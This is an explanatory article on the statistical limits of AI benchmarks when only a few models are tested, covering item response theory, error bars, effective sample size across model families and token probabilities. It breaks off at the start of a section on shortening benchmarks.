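# Statistical limits of measuring AI systems when only a handful of models exist

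## Background: questions, models and the two sample sizes

An AI evaluation gives AI models a set of questions or tasks and scores the results. A set that many people use is called a benchmark, and each question or task in it is an item. Most readers of a benchmark just want a score for each model. Researchers also use the same answers to conclude that some questions are harder than others, that two benchmarks measure the same ability, that a few underlying skills explain most results, or that models are improving at a certain rate.

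The statistical methods behind these conclusions come largely from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, and were designed for exams that thousands of people take. An AI evaluation usually has plenty of questions but few models, often a dozen or so, and several of those may be versions of one another. This shortage of models barely affects some conclusions but seriously weakens others, which adding questions cannot fix.

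### The response matrix

Behind every benchmark score lies a table with one row per model and one column per item, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, introduces this response matrix as the data structure common to all AI evaluations. A made-up example with four models and five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
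|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Share correct | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% | |

Real matrices tend to have few rows (models) and very many columns (items). In the Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory of more than 80 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 48 models and 12,257 items. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, has 19 models and 1,792 items. BBQ, a test for social bias, has seven models and 58,492 items. Evaluations of agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, have the fewest rows. Nine of the 16 entries under that heading have fewer than 20, and AndroidWorld, which tests the operation of a phone, has three. Each row in these agent tables is a model plus its scaffold, the surrounding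 software that lets it use tools, so two rows may share a model. Some matrices have many more rows, such as a Korean leaderboard in the same inventory with 1,159, but most of the interest in frontier systems is in other benchmarks.

The few models may also fall into a strong group and a weak group, whereas human abilities in a large exam often roughly follow a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions modelled on six real benchmarks. The estimation methods that can handle very large benchmarks gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or when the distribution of their abilities was far from bell-shaped.

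### Rows, columns and error bars

An evaluation has two sample sizes, the number of items and the number of models. Its results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The average of a row is that model's score, and its precision depends on the number of items. Averaging a column gives the share of models that got the item right, which is estimated more precisely when there are more models.

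For the row, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A score s on n right-or-wrong items then has the standard error

√( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. Four times as many items halve the error. The same formula works for a column, but now n is the number of models, and an evaluator who can add a thousand items in an afternoon cannot add a thousand models.

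When an analyst computes a statistic across models, each model contributes one data point. This is true of a correlation between two benchmarks, a trend line over models' release dates, and a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. Adding items to a benchmark makes each data point more precise but does not add data points.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) tested both parts of this by simulation in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. With 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 models, the uncertainty about the items' properties fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. With 100 models and between 25 and 1,000 items, the uncertainty about the models' abilities fell at the same rate with the number of items. Human testing shows the same asymmetry. The Chicago firm Measurement Research Associates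 compared a large and a small sample of exam candidates and found that the small sample gave less accurate estimates of the items' properties, but the exam separated its candidates almost as well, with a separation figure of 0.86 against 0.89 for the large sample.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The share of models that answer an item correctly is an awkward measure of its difficulty, because it depends on which models took the test. An item that 75% of last year's models got right may be trivial for every current model. Item response theory (IRT) addresses this by giving each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and calculating the chance of a right answer from the two.

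The simplest version is the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter or 1PL model. If a model has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%, when ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and analysts often put it at the average ability.

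Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, explains the benefits of this simplicity. On any item, the ratio of model A's odds of success to model B's depends only on their abilities, because the item's difficulty cancels out. Two models can therefore take different items and still be measured on a common scale. The number of right answers also contains all the information about ability in the answers, so an average score loses none of it. Both properties hold only if the Rasch model fits the data.

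The two-parameter (2PL) model lets items differ in a second respect:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the item's discrimination, how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability is one logit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if the discrimination is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5. Right answers on items with high discrimination now count for more, so two models with equal scores can get different ability estimates.

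The 2PL model requires estimating two numbers from each column of the matrix, where Rasch requires one, and it is doubtful that even a couple of hundred models are enough for this. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 172 language models to questions from 22 datasets. They found that 2PL did no better than Rasch, and thought this was probably because there were too few test-takers. By contrast, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, and their tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on every benchmark.

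Both results can be right. Items may really differ in discrimination while the data remain too thin to show by how much, and a further check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues points that way. They split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL model to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half these items kept only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both of which test whether models refuse harmful requests. The items at the top of the first list were there partly by luck. (Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised the figures to 68% and 76%.)

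Difficulty on its own is easier to estimate, and there is a simple formula for its error. In the Rasch model an answer carries an amount of information equal to P(1 − P), which is greatest when the outcome is a toss-up and close to nothing when it is a foregone conclusion. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the standard error of a model's ability as one over the square root of this information, summed over the items. Ability and difficulty play mirror-image roles in the Rasch formula, so the same sum over models gives the error of an item's difficulty. With N models, a share p of which answer correctly, it comes to roughly

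1 / √( N p(1 − p) )

This is somewhat optimistic, because it treats the models' abilities as known and uses the average success rate in place of each model's own chance of success, which overstates the information when the models differ a lot.

### Twelve models and 500 items

Suppose 12 models take a benchmark of 500 items. That makes 6,000 answers, which is a lot of data for some purposes.

One of the models scores 70%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 66% to 74%. The standard error of its estimated ability is about 0.10 on the logit scale, and most people would accept either level of error.

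Now take an item that 9 of the 12 models answer correctly. The ordinary formula for the interval works poorly with so few observations, and statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, which collects every true success rate under which a result like 9 out of 12 would be unsurprising. It runs from about 47% to 91%. The item could be a coin-flip for models of this kind, or it could be one that they almost never miss. The Rasch difficulty has a standard error of 0.67 logits, nearly seven times that of the ability, and bringing it down to the same 0.10 would take about 560 models. (For human tests, Wright and Tennant (1996), in *Sample Size Again*, put the number of people who fix a difficulty to within half a logit, with 99% confidence, at 200.)

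Comparisons between items are even less precise, because both difficulty estimates are uncertain. If 9 models solve one item and 6 solve another, the estimated gap in difficulty is 1.1 logits. A real gap of that size would be substantial, but the standard error is about 0.9. An analyst who sorts 500 items by these estimates will place the very easy and very hard ones roughly correctly, but much of the order in between will be noise.

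Suppose next that the 12 models also take a second benchmark, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The usual way to get an interval is Fisher's z transformation, which converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

On this scale the standard error is about 1/√(N − 3), or one third for 12 models. Converting the ends of the interval back to correlations gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.94. At the bottom of that range, scores on one benchmark account for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. At the top they account for almost nine tenths, and running both benchmarks would be close to a waste of money. With 100 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.72 to 0.86. The formula does not include the number of items, though very short tests add noise to the scores, which pulls the observed correlation towards zero.

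The last case is an item that all 12 models answer correctly. Maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, picks the difficulty that makes the observed answers most probable. Lowering the difficulty always makes 12 correct answers slightly more probable, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. (If all 12 models get the item wrong, it goes to plus infinity.) This can happen even when the item is not especially easy. If each model independently has a 90% chance of answering correctly, all 12 succeed 28% of the time, and in a benchmark of 500 such items, about 141 would have no finite difficulty estimate. The Wilson interval for 12 correct answers out of 12 still extends down to 76%.

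The 2PL model has its own, similar failure. When every model above some ability answers an item correctly and every model below it answers incorrectly, the item's discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that small samples of test-takers make both failures more likely.

The common response is to delete items on which every model gave the same result, as both they and Truong and colleagues did. This doesn't change the ranking of the models in the table, since such an item gives each of them the same credit. But it is a drawback when building a test for other models, because a weaker thirteenth model might well have failed an item that the first twelve all passed. Which items remain also depends partly on chance.

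### Why reruns are not new models

Models are scarce but easy to run repeatedly. Running each of the 12 models ten times gives more data about those models, but the sample still contains only 12 models. Language models generally choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. When a person is asked the same question repeatedly, memory and practice affect the later answers. Repeated runs of an AI model can be independent, and their average estimates the chance that the model answers that item correctly, which human testing never observes directly.

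The repeats cannot show how a different model would behave. Miller works out the equivalent point for questions. The uncertainty of a model's score comes from the choice of questions and the randomness of each answer, and rerunning the model reduces only the second. In his example, where the chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a second run of every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four runs in total cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

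The same arithmetic applies when items and models swap roles. If the chance of success on a single item varies evenly between 0 and 1 across models, one run from each of 12 models gives the item's average success rate a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Ten runs per model reduce the error to 9 points, and unlimited runs reduce it only to 8, because the differences between models remain. Treating the 120 runs as 120 models would give an error of 4.6 points, half the true one. Takayama and Shimizu state the general rule that repeated queries to a fixed model may reduce noise but create no additional independent respondents.

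Reruns still help. If 12 models each have a 90% chance of answering an item correctly and all happen to do so, the item has no finite difficulty estimate. Running each model ten times will almost certainly produce some failures and make the estimate finite. The new estimate describes those 12 models better, but it is still based on only 12 models.

### Why related models count for less

Models from the same developer often share training data, a base model or a training method, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Such a group is called a model family. Takayama and Shimizu came across this effect in records of several thousand models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects. For high school government and politics, they plotted each model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the right answers. The points fell into separate curved bands, and the upper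 band consisted mostly of models descended from those of one company, Mistral. Models with similar averages did well on different items, and models in the same family tended to do well on similar ones.

A second member of a family therefore brings less news than a stranger would. The standard correction comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or village resemble one another. If n models fall into families of m members each, and r is the correlation between the results of two members of the same family, the effective number of models is

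n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The denominator, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the factor by which correlation within families increases the variance of an average, where m − 1 is the number of relatives each model has and r is the correlation between them. If twelve models come from four families of three and the within-family correlation is 0.5, their average has the same variance as an average of 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6 independent models. This effective number is 12 when the correlation is zero and falls to 4, the number of families, when the correlation is 1.

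Miller describes the same relationship for questions that come in groups. The more correlated the scores within a group, the fewer independent observations the group provides, and a group with perfectly correlated scores counts as one. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of real models' scores.

For the item that 9 of 12 models solved, an effective sample of 6 widens the interval from 47–91% to about 36–94%. The formula also shows that collecting more versions of familiar models has limited benefit. With four families and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 8 as the families grow, so forty models from those families are worth about 7 independent ones. Money may be better spent on one model from a fifth developer than on ten more from the first four.

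The formula's result is only as accurate as the value of r used, and r is hard to estimate. The estimate has to come from the same few families, r may differ from one item to the next, and developers do not always disclose what a model descends from. The formula is also exact only for averages over families of equal size. For correlations and factor analyses, it gives a rough idea of how much smaller the effective sample is.

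### What the models are a sample of

Every interval above for an item or a correlation treats the 12 models as a random sample from a larger population of models. Whether that is sensible depends on the claim.

A company choosing between three models wants to know how those three would do on other questions of the same kind, so it has to account for the sampling of questions but not of models. Most of Miller's paper is about problems of this sort. To compare two models, he recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and computing the standard error of the average difference. This method needs only the two models and works well with a few thousand questions. Similarly, for someone interested only in these 12 models, the count of 9 that answered a question correctly has no error bar, apart from whatever a rerun would change, and the correlation of 0.8 just describes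 how the 12 models' scores line up.

Other claims are about models in general, such as "this item is easy for language models". "Benchmark A is a good substitute for benchmark B" is also a general claim if someone plans to drop B and rely on A for the next release. For claims like these, the 12 models are evidence about models that are not in the table, so the wide intervals apply. Stanford AIMS Lab takes the same view in its measurement model, where both the abilities of models and the difficulties of items are draws from a population.

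A fair objection to treating these models as a random sample is that nobody drew them at random. A handful of companies decided what to build and release, evaluators picked from the models they could access, and the models people most want to know about do not exist yet. Takayama and Shimizu similarly warn that adding models to an analysis does not make it representative of a population that keeps changing and that nobody selected at random. But the uncertainty remains, because anyone who predicts how the next model will behave needs some idea of how much models differ, and the differences among existing models are the main evidence. It is more reasonable to conclude that the intervals are too narrow for claims about future models, since they account for chance in a random draw but not for the possibility that next year's models will be fundamentally different.

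With IRT, the same item difficulties still apply if next year's models are simply more able, because a Rasch difficulty is supposed not to depend on which models took the test. But a new training method that makes one type of question easy and leaves the rest alone would change the order of difficulty, so the old difficulties would no longer apply. IRT also does not reduce the standard error of 0.67 logits, which comes from having only 12 answers to the item.

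### The bootstrap and Bayesian estimation

The formulas above cover averages, difficulties and simple correlations. For more complicated results, analysts mostly rely on two general methods.

The bootstrap resamples the data with replacement many times, recomputes the result each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. An analyst can resample items, models or whole families of models (a cluster bootstrap), depending on which kind of sampling the claim involves. With only a dozen models, though, every resample of models is drawn from the same dozen.

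Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior, which is a distribution over the values that an unknown quantity might have. The result is a posterior distribution, from which the analyst takes an estimate and a 95% credible interval. If the prior makes extreme values unlikely, even the item that all 12 models answered correctly gets a finite difficulty estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the prior.

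## How many test-takers are needed to calibrate a question

A prior can make up for missing answers, but organisations that run human exams have usually preferred to find more test-takers. In psychometrics, item calibration means estimating an item's difficulty and other properties from people's answers. The number of people needed depends on how precise the estimates must be and how many properties each item has. Recommendations usually range from about 30 to 2,000 people, and most sets of AI models are near the bottom of that range or below it.

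### What human testing requires

The figures that Wright and Tennant quote for the Rasch model come from Linacre's *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (1994), which bases them on the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty. If test-takers have a 50% chance of answering the item correctly, each answer provides 0.25 units of information, and N answers give a standard error of 2/√N. If 87% or 13% succeed, each answer provides about 0.11 units, and the standard error rises to 3/√N. Most items on a well-chosen test have standard errors between these two values.

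A 99% confidence interval extends 2.6 standard errors either way, so keeping a question's estimated difficulty within 1 logit of its true value requires a standard error of at most 1/2.6, or 0.385. That takes 27 people in the favourable case and 61 in the unfavourable one, and Linacre settles on 50. Keeping the estimate within half a logit takes four times as many people, between 108 and 243. Wright and Tennant put this number at 200, while Linacre's current table gives 150. At 95% confidence, 30 people are enough for 1 logit and 100 for half a logit. Linacre recommends 250 for high-stakes exams.

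One logit is a wide margin of error. Linacre cites a finding that it corresponds to about one grade level in many school subjects. AI evaluators often want to detect smaller differences. For example, two models that score 70% and 73% on items of equal difficulty are only 0.15 logits apart.

With 12 models, the same formulas give a standard error between 0.58 and 0.87 logits, and a 99% interval of at least 1.5 logits either way. Linacre also gives a rule of thumb that an item needs at least eight right and eight wrong answers to estimate its difficulty to within 1 logit with reasonable confidence. Twelve models cannot meet that condition for any item, and an item that 90% of models get right would need about 80 models.

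Under the Rasch model, if every AI model answers every item, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models got it right. Twelve models can produce 13 different totals, but totals of 0 and 12 give no finite estimate. Twelve models can therefore give a benchmark at most 11 distinct finite difficulty values, whether it has 500 items or 12,000.

Requirements rise when each item has more properties. The three-parameter (3PL) model adds a guessing rate c to the difficulty and discrimination of the 2PL model, because even a weak test-taker will sometimes pick the right option on a multiple-choice item:

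P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Hulin, Lissak and Drasgow (1982), in *Recovery of two- and three-parameter logistic item characteristic curves*, simulated exams with 200 to 2,000 people and 15 to 60 items. They compared each item's estimated curve, which gives the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability, with the true one. For the 2PL model, 500 people and 30 items seemed adequate for some purposes. The 3PL model seemed to need 1,000 people and 60 items for highly accurate estimates.

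Guidelines for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what schoolchildren know, typically require 2,000 students per item for assessments that report only national results, according to Xi and Mazzeo (2023), in *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size on Group-Score Proficiency Estimates*. The convention dates from the 1980s and is twice the usual 1,000 for the 3PL model. The requirement is per item because no student takes the whole test. The 2017 mathematics assessment for eighth-graders spread 177 items over 50 booklets, and each student had an hour for one booklet.

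Such numbers are needed in large part because guessing rates are hard to estimate. Only people who would fail an item without guessing provide information about how often guessing succeeds, and an easy item has very few of them. Xi and Mazzeo simulated the 2017 assessment with different numbers of students. The true guessing rates of the 104 items that used the 3PL model had a standard deviation of 0.08. With 500 students per item, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.04 because they bunched around a common value. For some very easy items, even the entire population of about 140,000 students was not enough to estimate the guessing rate accurately.

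An item's discrimination is harder to estimate than its difficulty but easier than its guessing parameter. If the true discrimination is 1, each answer carries P(1 − P)(θ − b)² units of information about it. Test-takers whose ability matches the item's difficulty contribute nothing, since they have a 50% chance of answering correctly whatever the discrimination is. Those far above or below contribute little, since their answers are nearly certain. For an item of middling difficulty and test-takers whose abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average is 0.144 units per answer, so the standard error is about 2.6/√N for N test-takers. The table applies this formula and Linacre's range for difficulty to various numbers of test-takers.

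| Test-takers | Standard error of difficulty (logits) | Standard error of discrimination (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58–0.87 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.14–0.21 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.06 |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that the test-takers' abilities are known and that the test-takers are unrelated to one another. Linacre suggests making a sample 10% to 40% larger when there are other disturbances, such as differences in testing conditions.

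Any general rule also depends on assumptions about the items and the people. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory*, a tutorial by Schroeders and Gnambs, recommends simulating the planned test instead. The researcher assumes plausible abilities and item properties, generates answers from them, fits the IRT model and measures how far the estimates are from the assumed values. Repeating this for several sample sizes shows how many people to recruit. An AI evaluator usually cannot choose the number of models, but the same simulation shows how large the errors will be.

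### Why small samples favour the Rasch model

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, argued in his book chapter *Small N Justifies Rasch Model* (1983) for using the simple Rasch model when there are few test-takers. A simple model that is slightly wrong can give better estimates than a more realistic one, because the realistic one has more parameters to estimate from the same answers.

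Suppose that the true discriminations of a test's items average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst who uses the Rasch model treats them all as equal and is typically wrong by 0.2. An analyst who estimates them by fitting the 2PL model to 100 test-takers is typically wrong by 0.26. With 12 test-takers, the 2PL error is 0.76, almost four times the Rasch error. The 2PL estimates become more accurate than the Rasch assumption only above about 170 test-takers. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, they become more accurate above about 28.

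This calculation helps explain the mixed results for AI models. Truong and colleagues saw no gain from the 2PL model with 172 AI models, which is close to the break-even number in this example. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models to check the discriminations, each half had at most 96, far below the 500 that Hulin and colleagues suggest, so it is unsurprising that the top items lost most of their apparent advantage.

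Finch and French (2019), in *A Comparison of Estimation Techniques for IRT Models With Small Samples*, also found that small samples work better for simple models. For the Rasch model, as few as 100 people could give reasonably accurate estimates.

A more recent simulation extends the comparison to samples as small as those in AI evaluation. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied test equating, which uses shared items to put scores from different versions of a test on one scale. They simulated groups of 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 people taking tests of 20 to 80 items, and ran each of 400 combinations of conditions 1,000 times. The true discriminations had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the example above.

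The estimated discriminations had a correlation with the true ones of 0.47 with 100 people and 0.73 with 500. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the real differences that the estimates captured, about a fifth with 100 people and half with 500. Weber and colleagues call the estimates from groups of 25 or 50 unacceptable. They think 100 people may be enough in some low-stakes settings, and recommend at least 500 where the results have serious consequences for individuals.

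The estimation also failed to converge on an answer in many of the small groups. With 100 people it converged at least 98% of the time, but in the worst combination of few people and many items it converged only 36% of the time. Each additional 20 items lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points on average. This is a problem for AI benchmarks, which have far more items than any test in the simulation.

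The results for difficulty show why a correlation can be misleading. Across all conditions, the estimated difficulties had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, but the average root-mean-square error was 8.1, on a scale where the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. A few extremely large estimates can produce an error of that size while leaving the order of the items mostly intact. The estimates as a whole could be good enough to rank items roughly, but not to measure how much harder one item is than another.

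### Estimation methods for large benchmarks

Estimation software written for human exams also has to cope with response matrices that may have a few dozen rows and 12,000 columns. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues compared four methods that recent studies of benchmarks have used. They applied them under three common IRT models and checked the resulting rankings, predictions of performance and estimates of item properties. The methods work as follows:

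- Marginal maximum likelihood treats abilities as draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. It averages over the abilities each test-taker might have and looks for the item properties that make the observed answers most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, a Bayesian method, draws many plausible combinations of abilities and item properties, with the more probable combinations coming up more often. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty.
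- Variational inference, also Bayesian, approximates the posterior distribution with a simpler one that a computer can fit quickly. The approximation tends to understate uncertainty.
- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator trains two networks side by side, one for the models and one for the items, and combines their outputs in an IRT formula.

Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while scalable methods give unreliable results when the set of models is small or unusually distributed. Many real benchmarks are too large for the classical methods and have too few models for the scalable ones.

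The shape of the ability distribution matters because a method has to rely on assumptions where the data don't determine an estimate. Suppose six of 12 models are frontier systems with abilities around 2 logits, and the other six are small models around −1. An item that all the frontier models solve and all the small ones fail could have a difficulty anywhere in the gap between them, and no model has an intermediate ability that would narrow the range. A large exam would include people with intermediate abilities, and their answers would narrow it.

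*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the neural estimator to only 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Its IRT model has four properties per item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate, and a ceiling below 100% for items that even a very able model sometimes gets wrong. The estimator therefore had to fit about 167,000 item properties from about 502,000 answers, or only three answers per property.

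Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 different patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must share a pattern with other items. No estimator can tell such items apart from these answers alone, although their real difficulties and discriminations surely differ. Zhou and colleagues' conclusions about whole benchmarks, such as their finding that mainstream ones are often too easy for current models, are more reliable because they average over thousands of items.

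*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) makes the related criticism that Zhou and colleagues judged their estimator, and the Bayesian methods they compared it with, only by the accuracy of the best estimates and the reliability of the rankings. The later paper adds credible intervals for the models' abilities and the probability that one model is better than another. These additions show which differences between models are too small to trust, but they don't make the estimates more precise.

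### Probabilities in place of right and wrong answers

Another approach is to get more information from each model. On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to every option before it picks one. A model that gives the right option 55% and a model that gives it 99% both get a 1 in the response matrix, although the second did better.

Takayama and Shimizu developed a way to calibrate items from probabilities and right-or-wrong answers together. It borrows a technique that economists devised for outcomes that are fractions, such as the share of a company's workers who join its pension plan. For an item on which the 2PL formula gives a chance of success P, and a model puts probability q on the right option, the method adds

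q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

to the total that it maximises. When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula for a right or wrong answer, so both kinds of data can go into the same calculation. A model with both kinds of record gets one ability. The central assumption is that the probabilities and the right-or-wrong answers have the same average, namely P.

If that assumption holds, a probability is never noisier than a right-or-wrong answer. Any number q between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the variance of q is at most P(1 − P), the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. How much smaller it is depends on the model. Takayama and Shimizu chose a standard deviation of 0.11 for a probability at P = 0.5 in their simulations, compared with 0.5 for a right-or-wrong answer.

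In the simulation, model abilities followed a bell curve, and items varied widely in difficulty and discrimination. Each model had five readings per item, whether it supplied probabilities or another kind of reading. Using probabilities reduced the errors in the estimated item properties at every sample size, but the errors still shrank only with the square root of the number of models.

Starting from 100 models with answers scored right or wrong, adding 50 models with answers scored as probabilities reduced the error in the item properties slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The ability estimates of the original 100 models barely improved, because those models had not answered any more questions.

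When Takayama and Shimizu started from 100 models with probabilities and added models with right-or-wrong answers, the errors in the item properties rose at first and fell again only as the number of added models grew. The method gives every reading the same weight, however noisy it is, so more data can make an estimate worse.

A plain average has the same problem. Suppose that every model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly. The average of 100 probabilities, each with a standard deviation of 0.11, has a standard error of 0.011. Adding 100 right-or-wrong answers and averaging all 200 values raises the standard error to 0.026. With 1,000 added answers, it is 0.014, still above the original 0.011. Giving noisier values less weight would remove the problem, and Takayama and Shimizu suggest this for future work. Until then, an evaluator with a good set of probabilities may get better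 item estimates by calibrating the items on those alone, then using the calibrated items to measure the other models.

The simulations probably overstate how much probabilities help with real models. Every simulated model follows the 2PL curve apart from random noise, whereas a real model may be much better or worse at a particular item than its overall ability suggests. The bands of related models that Takayama and Shimizu saw in their real data are an example. A probability removes the luck of a single answer, much as unlimited reruns would, but these differences between models remain. In the earlier example of 12 models whose chances of success on an item vary evenly between 0 and 1, exact probabilities would reduce the error of the average success rate from 14 percentage points to 8. The 12 probabilities would then be as informative as 36 right-or-wrong answers from different models,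 a useful improvement but still far short of the hundreds of test-takers in human calibration.

### When a token probability measures something else

Many models do not supply usable probabilities. Some are run by companies that do not reveal them to outside users. Others write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the right option at the start of the reply is a poor guide to the final answer. Takayama and Shimizu note that such a system's chance of reaching the right answer need not match a token probability obtained with a different prompt. For reasoning models, the nearest equivalent is a pass rate, the share of repeated runs that end in the right answer. It requires many runs per item and is itself a noisy estimate.

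Even when a model has both probabilities and right-or-wrong answers, the two may not have the same average. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public collections of results on MMLU. They took probabilities for nearly 6,500 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers for 79 models from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. Only 22 models were in both, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher from the HELM answers than from the probabilities.

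Most of the difference seems to come from how a model's probabilities become an answer. HELM used a setting that makes a model choose its most probable option. If a model gives the right option 40% and the other three 20% each, it will answer correctly every time under HELM's setting, but the leaderboard records 0.4. When Takayama and Shimizu picked the most probable option from the leaderboard's probabilities, accuracy was much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction by model and subject. Prompts and model versions may also have differed between the two sources.

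Mixing data on answer probabilities with data on answers alone can change the estimates as well as their precision. If an evaluator has probabilities for open models but only answers for commercial ones, the difference in format alone might make the commercial models look better. Evaluating a few models both ways, with the same prompts, would at least show how much the format matters.

The same data show that thousands of models do not guarantee a good calibration. Of the 14,042 MMLU items, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that better models were no more likely to put a high probability on the right answer. These items have no definite difficulty in the 2PL model. They made up 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items but only 5 of the 193 on government and politics. The cause may be the models as much as the items. The collection includes models as old as Llama 2,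 and many were weak at mathematics. A difficult question cannot separate test-takers who are nearly all guessing, and these items might well have had a positive discrimination with newer models.

### Why ability estimates can be good when item estimates are poor

A model's ability is estimated from a whole row of the response matrix, so errors in the item difficulties, each estimated from a single column, mostly cancel. Suppose 500 items have been calibrated on 12 models, each difficulty has a standard error of 0.67 logits, and a new model takes the test. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.67/√500, or 0.03 logits. Even if the difficulties were known exactly, the new model's ability would have a standard error of about 0.10 because the number of questions is limited. Combining the two gives a standard error of 0.104. An error shared by all 500 difficulties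 does not cancel, but it moves every model up or down by the same amount.

Linacre cites 1976 work by the psychometricians Benjamin Wright and Graham Douglas with a similar finding for people. On tests of more than 20 items, random errors of up to half a logit in the item difficulties had a negligible effect on measured ability.

In the equating simulation by Weber and colleagues, doubling the number of people raised the correlation between true and estimated discriminations by 0.11, but the correlation for abilities by only 0.01. Doubling the length of the test raised the correlation for abilities by 0.07 and had no significant effect on the difficulty estimates.

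Under the Rasch model, item difficulties do not affect the ranking of AI models that took the same items, because a model with more right answers always gets a higher ability estimate. The 2PL model weights each item by its estimated discrimination, so errors in those estimates can change the ranking. With 12 AI models, the weights are mostly noise. If all 500 items discriminate equally and the estimates have a standard error of 0.76, the weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted score on 317 items. The weights also come from the same 12 models' answers, so they favour items that happen to agree with the provisional ranking. This may be one reason why Jiang and colleagues found unreliable rankings as well as unreliable item estimates in small sets of models.

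Errors in estimated item properties also don't cancel out when they bias scores in one direction. In Xi and Mazzeo's simulation, with 500 students per item, using estimated item properties hardly increased the standard errors of group averages, but it raised the averages by about 3% of a standard deviation for all students and 6% for those still learning English. The increase was largest among low-scoring students, and Xi and Mazzeo suspect that poorly estimated guessing rates caused it. The shift is small, but testing more students with the same items and estimates would not remove it.

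Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU results show a larger effect on individual models. For the 22 models in both collections, the typical standard error of ability was 0.175 when the calculation treated the item properties as known. Allowing for uncertainty in those properties raised it to 0.239, even though the calibration used thousands of models. Some subjects have only about 100 items, many of which carry almost no information about ability, so there are fewer errors to cancel one another out.

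Estimation errors cancel best when every item stays in the test. An analyst who keeps only the items with the highest estimated discriminations tends to select items whose discriminations were overestimated by chance, so the errors no longer average out to zero.

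## Short tests chosen from the answers of earlier models

Researchers shorten benchmarks because running every item is expensive, and they choose which items to keep deliberately. A developer may want to test dozens of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 13 million answers on six benchmarks to follow six models through training. With 50 items per benchmark, they would have needed about 140,000.

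A short test is useful only if it gives nearly the same results as the full benchmark. Researchers choose its items using the answers of models that have already taken the full benchmark, and many benchmarks have few such models.

### How to shorten a benchmark

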